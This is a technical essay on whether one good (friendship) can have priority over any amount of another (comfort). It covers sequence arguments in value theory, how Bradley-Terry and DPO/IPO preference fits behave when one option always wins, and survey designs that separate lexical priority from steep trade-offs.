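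Jensen's version of independence also includes the converse: if replacing one thing with another always gives a whole at least as good, then the replacement is itself at least as good. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) shows that this converse is unnecessary, and the replacements above never use it. Cato concludes that under the weaker principle that remains, even weak superiority between the ends of a chain requires strong superiority between some neighbours. He leaves open ways to avoid this conclusion, including giving up the weaker principle as well, or allowing that some pairs cannot be ranked and requiring only that a replacement never makes a whole worse.

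A lexicographic order satisfies independence, because adding the same bundle to two others does not change which has more friendship or, if they tie on friendship, which has more comfort. It must therefore have an abrupt break. In a chain of bundles that runs from friendship to comfort alone, some bundle is the last to contain any friendship, and it beats any number of copies of the next. Anyone who defends a lexicographic order has to say where the break falls, for example at which point the company of colleagues stops containing any friendship. Saturating value does not require such a break, but it violates independence.

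### The price of giving up independence

If we give up independence, the value of an hour of comfort can depend on how much comfort there is already. This is an ordinary idea within one life, but it is harder to accept when the units are people. Griffin's view interested philosophers as an answer to Derek Parfit's *repugnant conclusion*, that for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. A ceiling on the total value of barely worthwhile lives blocks that conclusion, but it also means that each additional person with such a life adds less as their number grows. Jensen can think of no reason, as far as doing good is concerned, why one of two equally well-off people should count for more than the other.

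Jensen reports another objection, from Arrhenius. Suppose a thousand excellent lives are better than any number of modest ones. Adding many people with barely worthwhile lives to the thousand makes the outcome better. But if we add enough of them, it seems at least as good for everyone to have a modest life instead, since everyone is then equal and most people gain. A population of modest lives is then better than the thousand excellent ones, which contradicts the assumption. Anyone who keeps the priority must deny that equality and the gains of the many can compensate for what the thousand lose.

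Arrhenius and Rabinowicz draw a dilemma from their theorem. If friendship is weakly superior to comfort, and a chain of goods runs from one to the other in marginal steps, then some good in the chain is weakly superior to one that is only marginally worse. One can find this unbelievable and reject superiority in any domain that contains such chains, or accept it and conclude that superiority need not be a radical difference in value. According to Jensen, Arrhenius treats the result as an argument against superiority, while Rabinowicz is willing to accept superiority between goods of nearly equal value.

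The halving figures illustrate Rabinowicz's position. If the first hour of one good is worth 5 and the first hour of another is worth 4.95, their limits are 10 and 9.9. Seven hours of the better good are worth 9.92, which is more than any amount of the other. The better good is therefore weakly superior, even though it is only 1% better. Strong superiority would be far more demanding, because all the hours of the other good after the first could add no more than 0.05 in total.

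Jensen argues that weak superiority depends on how the value of further units develops, not on the difference in value between single units. A good can even be weakly superior to one whose first unit is worth more. Suppose the first hour of comfort is still worth 2, but each further hour adds nine tenths as much as the last. The limit on comfort's total value rises to 20, and four hours of it are worth more than any amount of the colleague's company, although one hour of comfort is worth less than one hour with the colleague.

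Arrhenius's case for rejection is strongest when the amounts are mixed. Suppose a thousand hours with a close friend are better than any number of hours with a marginally less close one. A thousand hours with the close friend plus a million hours of comfort are better still. Exchanging all of this for 1,001,000 hours with the less close friend makes a thousand hours marginally worse and a million clearly better, so it looks like an improvement, but superiority implies that it is a loss. Jensen answers that there is no contradiction, because weighing the hours one by one assumes independence. He accepts that the example may still count against superiority here, since the value of time with the less close friend would have to fall extremely fast.

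Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that the right response may depend on the goods. It is hard to believe that enough pleasure of one intensity outranks any amount of slightly less intense pleasure. Superiority is more plausible if a good life has several ingredients, such as achievement and knowledge, that are valuable apart from how pleasant they are. Friendship and comfort seem closer to the second case, though a chain in which only the closeness of the friends varied would resemble the first.

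### Chains of small risks

*Continuity* is also the name of an axiom about lotteries. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires that some lottery between A and C, with a probability of A strictly between 0 and 1, be exactly as good as B. It is one of the axioms of expected utility theory, which ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes.

A discontinuous priority between amounts can satisfy the continuity axiom. In the halving example, two hours with the friend are worth 7.5, one hour is worth 5 and an hour of comfort is worth 2. A lottery with a chance of about 55% of the two hours, and comfort otherwise, has an expected value of 5, so it is as good as one hour with the friend for certain. The axiom holds, although no amount of comfort outweighs that hour. A lexicographic judge violates the axiom, because she will refuse any risk of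 losing an hour of friendship, however small, for the chance of an extra hour of comfort.

In 2001 Temkin argued that such refusals are hard to sustain. He imagined a chain of incomes that starts above a million dollars a year and falls to zero one dollar at a time. A small risk of losing one dollar seems worth taking for a large enough chance of gaining one, a view he called continuity for easy cases. Yet many people think that someone well off should not take any risk of losing everything, however small, for the chance of one extra dollar. Temkin claimed that these two views are inconsistent if betterness is transitive and replacing any prize in a lottery with an equally good prize or lottery leaves the lottery's value unchanged.

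Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, found that Temkin's proof assumed expected utility theory, which already contains the general continuity axiom he was trying to derive. They gave a better proof, which can be illustrated with five outcomes ranked from a (best) to e (worst). By continuity for easy cases, b is as good as some lottery between a and c, c is as good as one between b and d, and d is as good as one between c and e. Replacing d in the lottery for c, and then c in the lottery for b, gives a compound lottery that is as good as b, has no outcome better than a, and carries some risk of e. If all three lotteries are coin tosses, that risk is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. With coin tosses all along Temkin's chain of about a million incomes, the risk of ruin would still be above zero, at one divided by a number with about 301,000 digits.

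Some decision theorists reply that taking such a small risk is reasonable, and that people take larger ones whenever they cross a busy street to get a bargain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that the question is whether refusing the risk must be unreasonable.

Another proposal is to give lexical priority to whatever separates a satisfactory life from a disaster, so that no series of small losses leads from one to the other. But lotteries make every difference gradual. Even if people either have friendship or lack it, their chance of having it can be slightly higher or lower. A judge who ranks lotteries first by that chance will refuse to lower it by even one in a billion, no matter how much comfort is offered in return.

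The replacement of prizes is also open to doubt. Someone who values safety might find $1,000 for certain as good as a 90% chance of $3,000. If both options first depend on winning a coin toss, the same person may prefer the gamble on $3,000, because neither option is safe any longer. Economists know this kind of case from Maurice Allais. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that almost the same conclusion follows even without replacement, if continuity for easy cases applies to lotteries as well as to outcomes.

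They therefore reject continuity for easy cases. Somewhere along the chain, incomes stop being satisfactory. A person just above that border might reasonably refuse to take any risk of falling below it to gain one more dollar, even though the fall would be a small amount of money. Because the border is vague, no particular step looks like the exception, so the principle seems true everywhere. The puzzle of the heap has the same form, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does.

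### Degrees of truth

A similar diagnosis might apply to the chain from friendship to comfort, since the border between friendship and mere company is also vague. Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, examines a logic in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Philosophers often use this logic to deal with vagueness, though Knutsson leaves vagueness aside. He writes about bad things but notes that his points apply equally to goods.

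In such a logic, transitivity can take many forms. Suppose a chain has ten links, each a claim of the form "this is at least as good as that" which is true to degree 0.9. One form of transitivity guarantees that the claim about the two ends is at least as true as the least true link, so at least 0.9. Another multiplies the degrees, which guarantees only about 0.35. A third adds up the links' shortfalls and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0 after ten links and so guarantees nothing.

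Knutsson proves that the sequence argument survives under the form based on the least true link. If it is true to some degree that enough of the first good outweighs any amount of the last, the same is at least as true of some pair of neighbours. Under the subtracting form, the claim can be completely true of the ends without being completely true of any pair of neighbours, as long as there are at least four degrees of truth. In one of his examples using this form, the claim is true to degree 0.7 for the ends of a three-item chain and to degree 0.5 for each pair of neighbours. Under multiplication, the argument works if the claim about the ends is completely true, but it can fail if the claim is only true to a high degree.

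This lets a defender spread the break over several links instead of placing it at one. Knutsson finds most of the stronger forms of transitivity intuitively doubtful, but he does not defend any form as correct. He also leaves open whether some of the weaker forms would still require at least one link to be implausibly close to a full break.

### Raters along a chain

A researcher could test the sequence argument by asking raters to compare each good with its neighbour in various amounts. The theorems make the choice of amounts important. With the halving values, a rater asked only about single hours of the better good would choose three hours with the colleague over one with the friend, and three hours of comfort over one with the colleague. Seeing a reversal at every link, the researcher might wrongly conclude that enough comfort outweighs the hour with the friend.

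To test the chain, the researcher has to use the amount that wins each comparison as the amount to beat in the next. Once three hours with the colleague have beaten the friend, the researcher asks how much comfort would beat those three hours. For this rater no amount would, since the three hours are worth 5.25 and comfort stays below 4. A rater for whom every hour keeps its full value of 5, 3 or 2 would choose two hours with the colleague (6) over one with the friend, and then four hours of comfort (8) over those two, so the chain would reach comfort. If a rater's preferences are transitive, reaching comfort shows that some amount of it outweighs the amount of friendship at the start, though a chain that started with a hundred hours of friendship might still break.

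Actual raters may not be transitive. Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2019), in *Similarity and the trustworthiness of distributive judgements*, asked people to choose between saving more people from a smaller harm and fewer people from a greater one. Two-fifths of their subjects used a rule of thumb of saving the greater number when the harms are similar but the numbers are not. Neighbours in a sequence argument are similar in quality and can differ enormously in amount, so the rule can apply to them. Raters who applied it to a sequence from friendship to comfort would choose the larger amount at every step, but might still choose friendship when they compared it with comfort directly.

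A Bradley-Terry model fitted only to comparisons between neighbours would hide such a conflict. Suppose a chain has ten links, and at each one 75% of raters (odds of 3 to 1) choose the larger amount of the slightly worse good. The gaps between scores add up, so the odds multiply, and the model predicts that raters will choose the comfort at the end over the friendship at the start at odds of 3¹⁰ (59,049) to 1. It would predict this even if every rater would choose the friendship. Only direct comparisons between the two ends can reveal the disagreement, and no theorem shows whether the raters' mistake lies in the choice between the ends or in one of the ten small steps.

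## What does a Bradley-Terry fit do when the higher good always wins?

Suppose judges compare an afternoon with a friend to an afternoon on a sofa 100 times and choose the friend every time. If the choices are independent, the Bradley-Terry model gives this record a probability of (1/(1 + exp(−d)))^100, where d is the friend's lead in score. The probability is about 0.51 for a lead of 5, 0.995 for a lead of 10 and 0.9999998 for a lead of 20. A larger lead always makes the record more probable, so d has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

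Software still returns a finite gap between the two scores, because it stops at some point. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a reward model, improves the fit by adjusting the scores in small steps. With equal starting scores and a step size of 1 (applied to the average log-probability of the choices), the gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000, with no new data. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) notes that when a fitting procedure reaches its limit on the number of steps, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist.

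### When finite estimates exist

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford showed that, for any number of options, finite estimates exist if and only if each group has beaten the other at least once in every possible split of the options into two groups. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) also states this condition in terms of a network. If we draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, it must be possible to get from any option to any other by following the arrows. If comfort never beats friendship in the data, no arrow leads from a comfort option to a friendship option, and the condition fails.

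It also fails in many data sets that have nothing to do with priority. A single option that never loses or never wins is enough. Yan gives the example of the 2008 National Football League season, in which the Detroit Lions did not win a game. The Bradley-Terry fit puts them infinitely far below the other teams, but hardly anyone would conclude that they could never have won.

Ford's condition can fail even for a judge who trades friendship against comfort at a finite rate. Suppose a judge values an hour of friendship at exactly ten hours of comfort and never makes a mistake. The best bundle in the data never loses, so the condition fails, although the data may contain many reversals. If the researcher fits a weight for each good instead of a score for each bundle, weights of 10 and 1 predict every choice correctly, and weights of 100 and 10 give those choices higher probabilities, so both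 weights grow without limit. Their ratio stays finite because every reversal puts an upper limit on it. An infinite gap between scores is therefore a sign of perfect consistency, and it can occur even when the exchange rate is only ten to one.

### Penalised fits

A common remedy is to add a penalty for large scores. Fix the sofa's score at 0 and let the friend's score be d. If the friend wins n comparisons out of n, the researcher can minimise

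n log(1 + exp(−d)) + d²/2

The first term falls as the gap widens and the second rises. They balance where d(1 + exp(d)) = n, which gives the following results:

| Comparisons, all won by the friend | Fitted gap | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 100 | 3.36 | 96.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.23 | 99.93% |

The judges behave the same way in every row, and only the number of comparisons differs. The strength of the penalty matters just as much. With a penalty of d²/20, 100 comparisons give a gap of 5.25, the same as 1,000 comparisons give with a penalty of d²/2. As in other Bradley-Terry fits, the gap does not measure how much better the friend is, and here it does not measure how consistent the judges are either.

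This can mislead when a researcher compares two higher goods. Suppose the friend beats the sofa 1,000 times out of 1,000, and a concert beats the sofa 100 times out of 100. With the same penalty on each score, the friend gets 5.25 and the concert 3.36. The model then predicts that 87% of judges will choose the friend over the concert, although no judge has compared the two. The prediction comes entirely from the larger number of comparisons between the friend and the sofa.

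If one judge in the 1,000 comparisons picks the sofa, the estimated gap without a penalty drops from infinity to the natural logarithm of 999, or about 6.9. A second reversal lowers it to 6.2. The effect is the same whether the judge picked the sofa deliberately or by accident. With the penalty, the first reversal lowers the gap only from 5.25 to 5.09. This estimate is more stable, but readers can't tell from it whether any reversal occurred, since 836 comparisons with no reversals would give the same gap.

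Wide gaps are hard to estimate in any case. The information a comparison provides about a gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the better option wins. This is 0.25 when the scores are equal and about 0.0066 at a gap of 5, so about 38 comparisons at that gap provide as much information as one between equals. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) proves an upper bound on the error of a penalised fit. The bound grows exponentially with the largest true gap between any two options that judges compare, though the actual error may be much smaller.

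### Sorting the gaps before fitting

Butler and Whelan propose finding the infinite gaps first and estimating only the others. Their method looks for chains of wins. If A beat B and B beat C, a chain leads from A to C, even if nobody compared A with C. The gap between two options is finite if chains lead both ways and infinite if they lead only one way. If no chain connects the two options, any gap fits the data equally well.

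One of their examples, adapted here to friendship and comfort, shows that a single choice can produce an infinite gap. Suppose judges compare dinner with a friend and a walk with a friend twice, and each wins once. A sofa and a hot bath also win one comparison each against the other. One judge then chooses the dinner over the sofa. Every option has now won and lost at least once, but no chain of wins leads from either comfort to either friendship option. The fit therefore places both friendship options infinitely far above both comforts, even though nobody compared the walk with the bath.

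If a sixth judge chooses the sofa over the walk, a chain of wins leads from every option to every other, and all the gaps become finite. The dinner then leads the sofa by only 0.42, a 60% chance of winning. The walk trails the sofa by the same amount, so this one choice removes friendship's infinite lead and leaves the two goods equal on average.

The result also depends on which other terms the model includes. Judges may favour whichever option they see first, and Butler and Whelan show how to add a term for this order effect. Suppose the option shown first won each of the four comparisons within a pair, and the dinner beat the sofa even though the sofa came first. With the extra term, the model can predict all five original choices with certainty, including those that seemed to show a judge wavering between dinner and walk.

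Butler and Whelan rank options with infinite gaps between them by the share of comparisons each would win if it met every other option equally often. They count the chance of winning as one half where the data do not determine the gap. In the example with five choices and no term for order, the share is 83% each for the dinner and the walk, and 17% each for the sofa and the bath.

Yan's repair keeps all the scores finite by adding a small number of imaginary wins, ε, to both options in every pair that judges have compared. He proves that this gives a unique solution as long as the comparisons connect all the options, regardless of which options won. In his example, option 1 beat option 2 twice and lost once, option 4 beat option 3 twice and lost once, and option 1 beat option 4 in the only comparison between the two pairs. The data support the ranking 1, 2, 4, 3, which holds for every value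 of ε that he tries, but the size of the gap between options 1 and 4 depends on the ε the researcher chooses. The odds of option 1 beating option 4 are (1 + ε)/ε, which is 1,001 to 1 when ε is 0.001 and 1.5 to 1 when ε is 2.

An older version of the method, by Conner and Grant, also adds imaginary wins to pairs that nobody has compared. With this version, changing ε from 0.1 to 0.5 in the same example makes options 2 and 4 swap places, so even the ranking depends on the researcher's choice of ε.

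### Tiers of options

Another approach is to use a model that allows choices made with probability 1. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived scores from an axiom about choices from menus of any finite size. According to his *choice axiom*, the probability of choosing an option from a menu equals the probability that the choice falls within some part of the menu containing that option, multiplied by the probability of choosing the option when only that part is on offer. Suppose 90% of judges choose either the dinner or the walk, the two friendship options, from a menu that also offers the sofa and the bath, and 60% choose the dinner when only the dinner and the walk are available. Under the axiom, 54% (0.9 × 0.6) must then choose the dinner from the full menu.

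Luce also assumed that every option has some chance of beating every other. Together, the two assumptions give each option a single finite score, and choices between two options follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove that if one keeps the axiom but drops the other assumption, the options fall into ranked tiers. The judge always chooses from the highest tier available, and Luce's probabilities apply within that tier. For example, if dinner and walk are in a higher tier than sofa and bath, dinner and walk might split 60 to 40 whether or not sofa or bath is available, while sofa and bath split 70 to 30 when nothing from a higher tier is available.

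If the options are countable, two numbers per option are enough, one for the tier and one for the probabilities within it. The second number can't be compared across tiers. If the dinner is in a higher tier than the sofa, the sofa could have a second number of 100 and the dinner 0, and the dinner would still win every time. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (Caliari and Petri, 2025) makes a similar observation about a wider family of models in which a judge first narrows the menu and then chooses at random from what is left.

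Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show how tiers arise from ordinary scores. Each option has the score u/λ + α, where u is its tier number, α is its second number and λ is the level of noise. As λ shrinks towards zero, the gaps between tiers grow without limit, while those within a tier stay the same. Bradley-Terry estimates behave similarly when Ford's condition fails. The gaps are finite within each group whose members are all connected by chains of wins in both directions, and infinite between some of the groups.

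The fact that one tier always beats another does not show that any good has discontinuous priority, even if the probability of a reversal is known to be exactly zero. A tier contains particular options, such as an hour with a friend or a hundred hours of comfort, while a claim of priority covers every amount of comfort, including amounts that nobody has offered. An hour with a friend might be in a higher tier than a hundred hours of comfort but a lower tier than ten thousand. The error-free judge with an exchange rate of ten to one has a separate tier for every level of value, but she would put eleven hours of comfort above one hour of friendship.

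Priority also doesn't require tiers. The earlier scores put friendship more than 4 points above any amount of comfort, but every option still has some chance of winning, so they all share one tier.

The theorem also implies a version of the sequence argument. Under the choice axiom, two options belong to the same tier if each has some chance of beating the other. If judges waver at every link in the chain of goods from friendship to comfort, sometimes choosing one neighbour and sometimes the other, then all the goods in the chain are in one tier, and comfort must sometimes beat friendship. Judges who waver at every link but never choose comfort over friendship directly violate the axiom.

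Caliari and Petri's model can describe such judges. The judge keeps every option whose value is close enough to the best on the menu, then chooses among those with Luce's probabilities. Suppose the close friend has a value of 3, the colleague 2.2 and the sofa 1.4, and "close enough" means within 1. The judge wavers between friend and colleague and between colleague and sofa, but always chooses the friend over the sofa. This again doesn't establish a priority, because a larger amount of comfort could have a value of 5, and the judge would then always choose it over the friend.

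### Near-certain preferences in training

Developers of language models met the same problem when they began to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, still uses the Bradley-Terry formula but derives each response's score from the language model itself. A response scores highly if training has made it much more probable than it was under a *reference model*, usually the model before this training. A penalty is supposed to keep the trained model close to the reference model.

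In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that this penalty fails when one response always wins. The Bradley-Terry gap is then infinite, so the best solution gives the losing response a probability of zero, however strong the penalty. Small samples often produce such one-sided results. If 80% of people prefer one response, three judges will all choose it about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the older method, with a separate reward model, avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise that model, which keeps its scores finite.

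They proposed *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which aims for a fixed, finite gap instead. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and judges always prefer the first. IPO gives the preferred response a probability of 62% with a penalty strength of 1, and 99.3% with a strength of 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases. They confirmed the contrast in a small simulation with three possible responses, one of which beat the other two. DPO converged on the winner at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong.

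With two responses, IPO's target gap is proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the share of judges who choose the winner. A unanimous preference produces twice the gap of a 75% preference. Under Bradley-Terry, the gap is infinite for a unanimous preference and about 1.1 for a 75% preference. IPO's bounded gap makes training more stable, but its maximum depends on the penalty the developer chose, so we cannot infer a priority from its size.

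A fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order if the reference model favours the losing response too strongly, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. With a penalty strength of 0.1, IPO shifts the log-odds by 5. If the reference model favours the losing response by log-odds of 6, perfect training still leaves that response ahead by 1, or odds of about 2.7 to 1, even if every judge preferred the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises the uniform target for exaggerating slight preferences and understating strong ones, and uses a reward model to adjust the margin for each pair. But if that reward model comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, its gap for a pair with a unanimous record again depends on the penalty and the length of training. Raheja and Pochhi's 2026 survey still describes DPO as prone to overfitting.

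*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows that near-certain preferences also make predictions about other pairs unstable. Suppose judges choose the friend over the sofa 99% of the time and the sofa over a concert 2% of the time, and nobody compares the friend with the concert. Training is never exact, so one model might learn 99.99% for the first pair and another 98.01%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first model then predicts that the friend will beat the concert 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.) If the friend and the concert both always beat the sofa, no chain of wins connects them, and the data do not determine the gap between their scores.

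Xu and Kankanhalli tested this by training Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the training examples, and they varied how often the second beat the third. No example compared the first with the third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the trained model's preferences from near 0 to near 1, though not always where the theory predicted. They tentatively attribute this mismatch to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in training.

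They conclude that developers must either accept this instability or weaken the near-certain preferences. They suggest that accepting it may be better for a model whose only purpose is to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain, and that weakening the preferences may be better for general-purpose models. Replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with Thurstone's would not avoid the choice, which arises for any model in which the probability of winning depends smoothly on the gap between scores and approaches certainty only as the gap becomes infinite.

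## Which patterns of choice separate priority from a steep trade-off?

A wide gap between the scores of friendship and comfort can come from a priority, a steep trade-off or the settings used to fit the scores. Changes in raters' choices as the amounts change are more informative. The basic test offers a fixed amount of friendship, say one hour with a close friend, against k hours of comfort. The researcher increases k tenfold at each step and records how often raters choose friendship.

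Powers of ten are useful because the exchange rate could be almost any size. Ten equally spaced amounts up to 1,000 hours would all be too small to reveal a rate of 5,000 hours of comfort to one hour of friendship, while the first ten powers of ten, starting from 1, reach a billion hours.

Consider three raters. The first makes a steep trade-off, and her log-odds of choosing the friend are 5 − 0.001k, so she is evenly torn at 5,000 hours. For the second, comfort has saturating value. His log-odds are 5 − 3k/(k + 100), and no amount of comfort can lower them by more than 3. The third follows a lexicographic rule but presses the wrong button 1% of the time. They choose the friend this often:

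| Rater | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep trade-off | 99.3% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| Saturating value | 99.1% | 90.7% | 88.4% |
| Lexicographic rule, 1% error | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The second rater's share levels off at about 88.1%. Under Mill's majority rule, the second and third raters both rank the hour of friendship above any amount of comfort, and only the first rater ever reverses that ranking.

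One hundred answers at k = 10 and another hundred at k = 1,000 could not distinguish the first rater from the third. The first would pick comfort about 2.5 times in the 200 answers, and the third about twice. If a rater picked comfort once at each amount, that result would be only 1.3 times as probable under the lexicographic rule as under the trade-off. A single choice of the friend at 10,000 hours would be much stronger evidence, because it is about 148 times as probable under the rule as under the trade-off.

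A fourth kind of rater, who is harder to classify, values each extra hour of comfort less than the one before, but with no ceiling on the total. Her log-odds of choosing the friend might be 5 − 0.5 ln(1 + k), where ln is the natural logarithm. She chooses the friend 82% of the time at 1,000 hours and 60% at 10,000, and switches to comfort at about 22,000. Plotting log-odds instead of percentages helps distinguish her from the rater with saturating value. As k rises from 10 to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, the saturating rater's log-odds fall by 1.23, 1.23, 0.24 and 0.03, so the curve flattens. Hers keep falling by between 1.1 and 1.2 each time. The steep trader's fall by 0.09, 0.9, 9 and 90, so that curve looks flat until it suddenly drops.

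### Bounds on the exchange rate

Transport researchers run a similar test when they ask travellers to choose between a cheap, slow route and a fast, expensive one. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, work out what each choice implies about the value of the traveller's time. Travellers who choose the fast route value the time saved at the extra cost or more, and those who choose the slow route value it at the extra cost or less. Similarly, a rater who prefers an hour with the friend to 1,000 hours of comfort, but not to 10,000, has an exchange rate between those two numbers.

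A rater who never switches gives only a lower bound on the exchange rate. Someone who still chooses the friend at 10,000 hours might have an exchange rate of 20,000 or 20 million, or no exchange rate at all. Hess and colleagues point out that travellers will look lexicographic if the survey never offers a saving large enough to reach their threshold. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, also ask whether such answers reflect steep trade-offs and too narrow a range of offers.

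The obvious remedy is a wider range of offers, but Hess and colleagues also want the bounds on each person's rate to be close together, and they warn that very large offers make a survey less realistic. A researcher can get close bounds by asking in two stages, first raising the offers by powers of ten to find the interval in which a rater switches, then asking further questions to narrow it. If the switch comes between 1,000 and 10,000 hours, the next question might offer 3,000. It is harder to keep very large offers realistic, since few people can picture a million hours of comfort.

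The two options should differ only in friendship and comfort. When options differ in more than two attributes, a traveller who always picks the cheapest route may still be making trade-offs, because the more expensive routes might have had other disadvantages, such as less frequent services. The researcher should also vary which option appears on the left, since a bored rater who always clicks on the left would otherwise seem to have a firm preference.

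Some people never switch because they object to the offer. Hess and colleagues give the example of travellers who reject every toll road, however much time it saves, in the hope of influencing policy. They say researchers generally cannot distinguish such a protest from a very strong preference, or from a shortcut taken out of boredom, without further information from the respondent.

### When both options contain the same friendship

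Someone who doesn't care about comfort at all will also choose the friend at every k. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, similarly shows that in choices between gambles, people who look at only one attribute satisfy priority dominance, just as people with a lexicographic rule do. Priority dominance is the principle that no change in lower attributes can overturn a choice decided by the highest one.

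To separate the two, the researcher can give both options the same friendship and vary only the comfort. A lexicographic rater will now choose the option with more comfort, while a rater who is indifferent to comfort will pick at random. The traders will also favour more comfort, though not equally at every scale. If the value of a bundle is the sum of its parts, the hour of friendship cancels out, and the earlier formulas give these shares for the option with more comfort:

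| Rater | 1,000 hours against 10 | 10,000 hours against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep trade-off | 73% | 99.99% |
| Saturating value | 92% | 56% |
| Lexicographic rule, 1% error | 99% | 99% |
| Indifferent to comfort | 50% | 50% |

The difference in comfort has to be large to separate priority from a steep trade-off. The steep trader would choose 20 hours of comfort over 10 only 50.2% of the time, so a researcher who asked only this question would probably conclude that she was indifferent to comfort.

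This test can also distinguish saturating value from a lexicographic rule when the first test fails to. Suppose comfort can lower a rater's log-odds of choosing the friend by at most 0.3 instead of 3. He then chooses the friend between 99.1% and 99.3% of the time at every k, which looks like a lexicographic rule. But when both options contain the same friendship, he chooses 1,000 hours of comfort over 10 only 56% of the time, compared with 99% for the lexicographic rater. Comfort has little effect on his choices in either comparison, whereas it strongly affects the lexicographic rater's choices when friendship is equal.

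Exact equality may not be necessary. Under a *lexicographic semiorder*, the rater moves on to comfort whenever the difference in friendship is below a threshold. Hüyük and colleagues use a probabilistic version of this idea in their model. If option A offers d more hours of friendship than option B, the probability that friendship settles the choice in favour of A is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(d − ε)))

ε is the threshold, and α is how consistently the rater applies it. The model uses rewards that it infers from the data, but this example uses hours. Suppose ε is half an hour and α is 10. A lead of one hour settles the choice 99.3% of the time, regardless of comfort. A lead of half an hour settles it half the time, and comfort decides nearly all the remaining choices. With a lead of six minutes, comfort decides about 98% of the time.

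### Shrinking the friendship

The first test shows at most that one particular amount of friendship beats every amount of comfort on offer, which is evidence of weak superiority. To test for strong superiority, the researcher keeps comfort at its highest level and reduces the amount of friendship.

Suppose each hour of friendship adds 5 to the log-odds of choosing the friend, and smaller amounts add in proportion. Against 10,000 hours of comfort, the rater with saturating value chooses a full hour with the friend 88% of the time, half an hour 38% of the time and six minutes 8% of the time. For him, enough comfort can outweigh any amount of friendship under 36 minutes, but no amount of comfort can outweigh more than that, so friendship is weakly but not strongly superior. The lexicographic rater still chooses the friend 99% of the time when offered only six minutes.

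Offering less time with the friend can also expose a steep trade-off without requiring enormous amounts of comfort. The steep trader needs 5,000 hours of comfort to make up for an hour with the friend, but only about 83 hours to make up for a minute. When the choice is between one minute with the friend and 1,000 hours of comfort, the steep trader chooses the friend only 29% of the time, compared with 99% for the lexicographic rater. With a full hour of friendship against the same 1,000 hours, the two raters differed by less than one percentage point.

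Refusing to give up even a minute is stronger evidence of priority than refusing to give up an hour. But a rater whose choice reverses at one minute might still refuse to give up an hour for any amount of comfort. Jensen's result rules this out under independence, though saturating value violates independence. The reversal could also come from a lexicographic semiorder, if a minute is below the rater's threshold.

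The researcher can check for a threshold by offering the minute of friendship against one hour of comfort. If a minute is too little to count, the rater will nearly always take the hour. The steep trader will choose the minute of friendship slightly more often than not, about 52% of the time, because one hour of comfort is far less than the 83 hours she would need in exchange.

Psychologists have tried something similar with *protected values*, which people say they would not give up for any benefit. One example in Baron and Leshner's *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) is the belief that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. People who believe this often say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. But when Baron and Leshner reduced the size of the harm or its probability, fewer people treated the value as absolute.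 They suggest that people who call a value absolute are thinking of a violation of a certain size and probability, and that researchers could use choices about smaller violations to measure trade-offs.

The first suggestion fits weak superiority well, since a person could accept enough money for a small loss of forest but refuse any sum for a large loss. The second assumes independence, without which the price of one tree times the number of trees may not equal the price of the forest. Reducing the probability tests the continuity axiom for lotteries, which a lexicographic rater violates but a rater with saturating value can satisfy.

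### Groups of raters

Data sets often pool the answers of many raters, and the pooled curve may not describe any of them. Suppose 30% of raters follow the lexicographic rule with 1% error, and the other 70% are steep traders like the first rater. The group chooses the friend 99.2% of the time at 10 hours, 98.4% at 1,000 and 30.2% at 10,000. As k grows further, the traders all choose comfort and the curve levels off at 29.7%.

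Most of this group would choose enough comfort over the friend, and the pooled curve shows no priority, even though nearly a third of members would never knowingly make that choice. If 60% followed the priority rule instead, the share choosing the friend would never fall below 59%, so a majority would favour the friend at every amount of comfort. The pooled curve would then look much like that of a group in which the value of comfort levels off for everyone and each person chooses less consistently when the amounts are large.

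A floor can also appear when no one follows the rule. If 30% of the raters were traders with an exchange rate of five million hours instead of 5,000, the pooled curve would level off at almost the same height and stay there until the amounts reached the millions.

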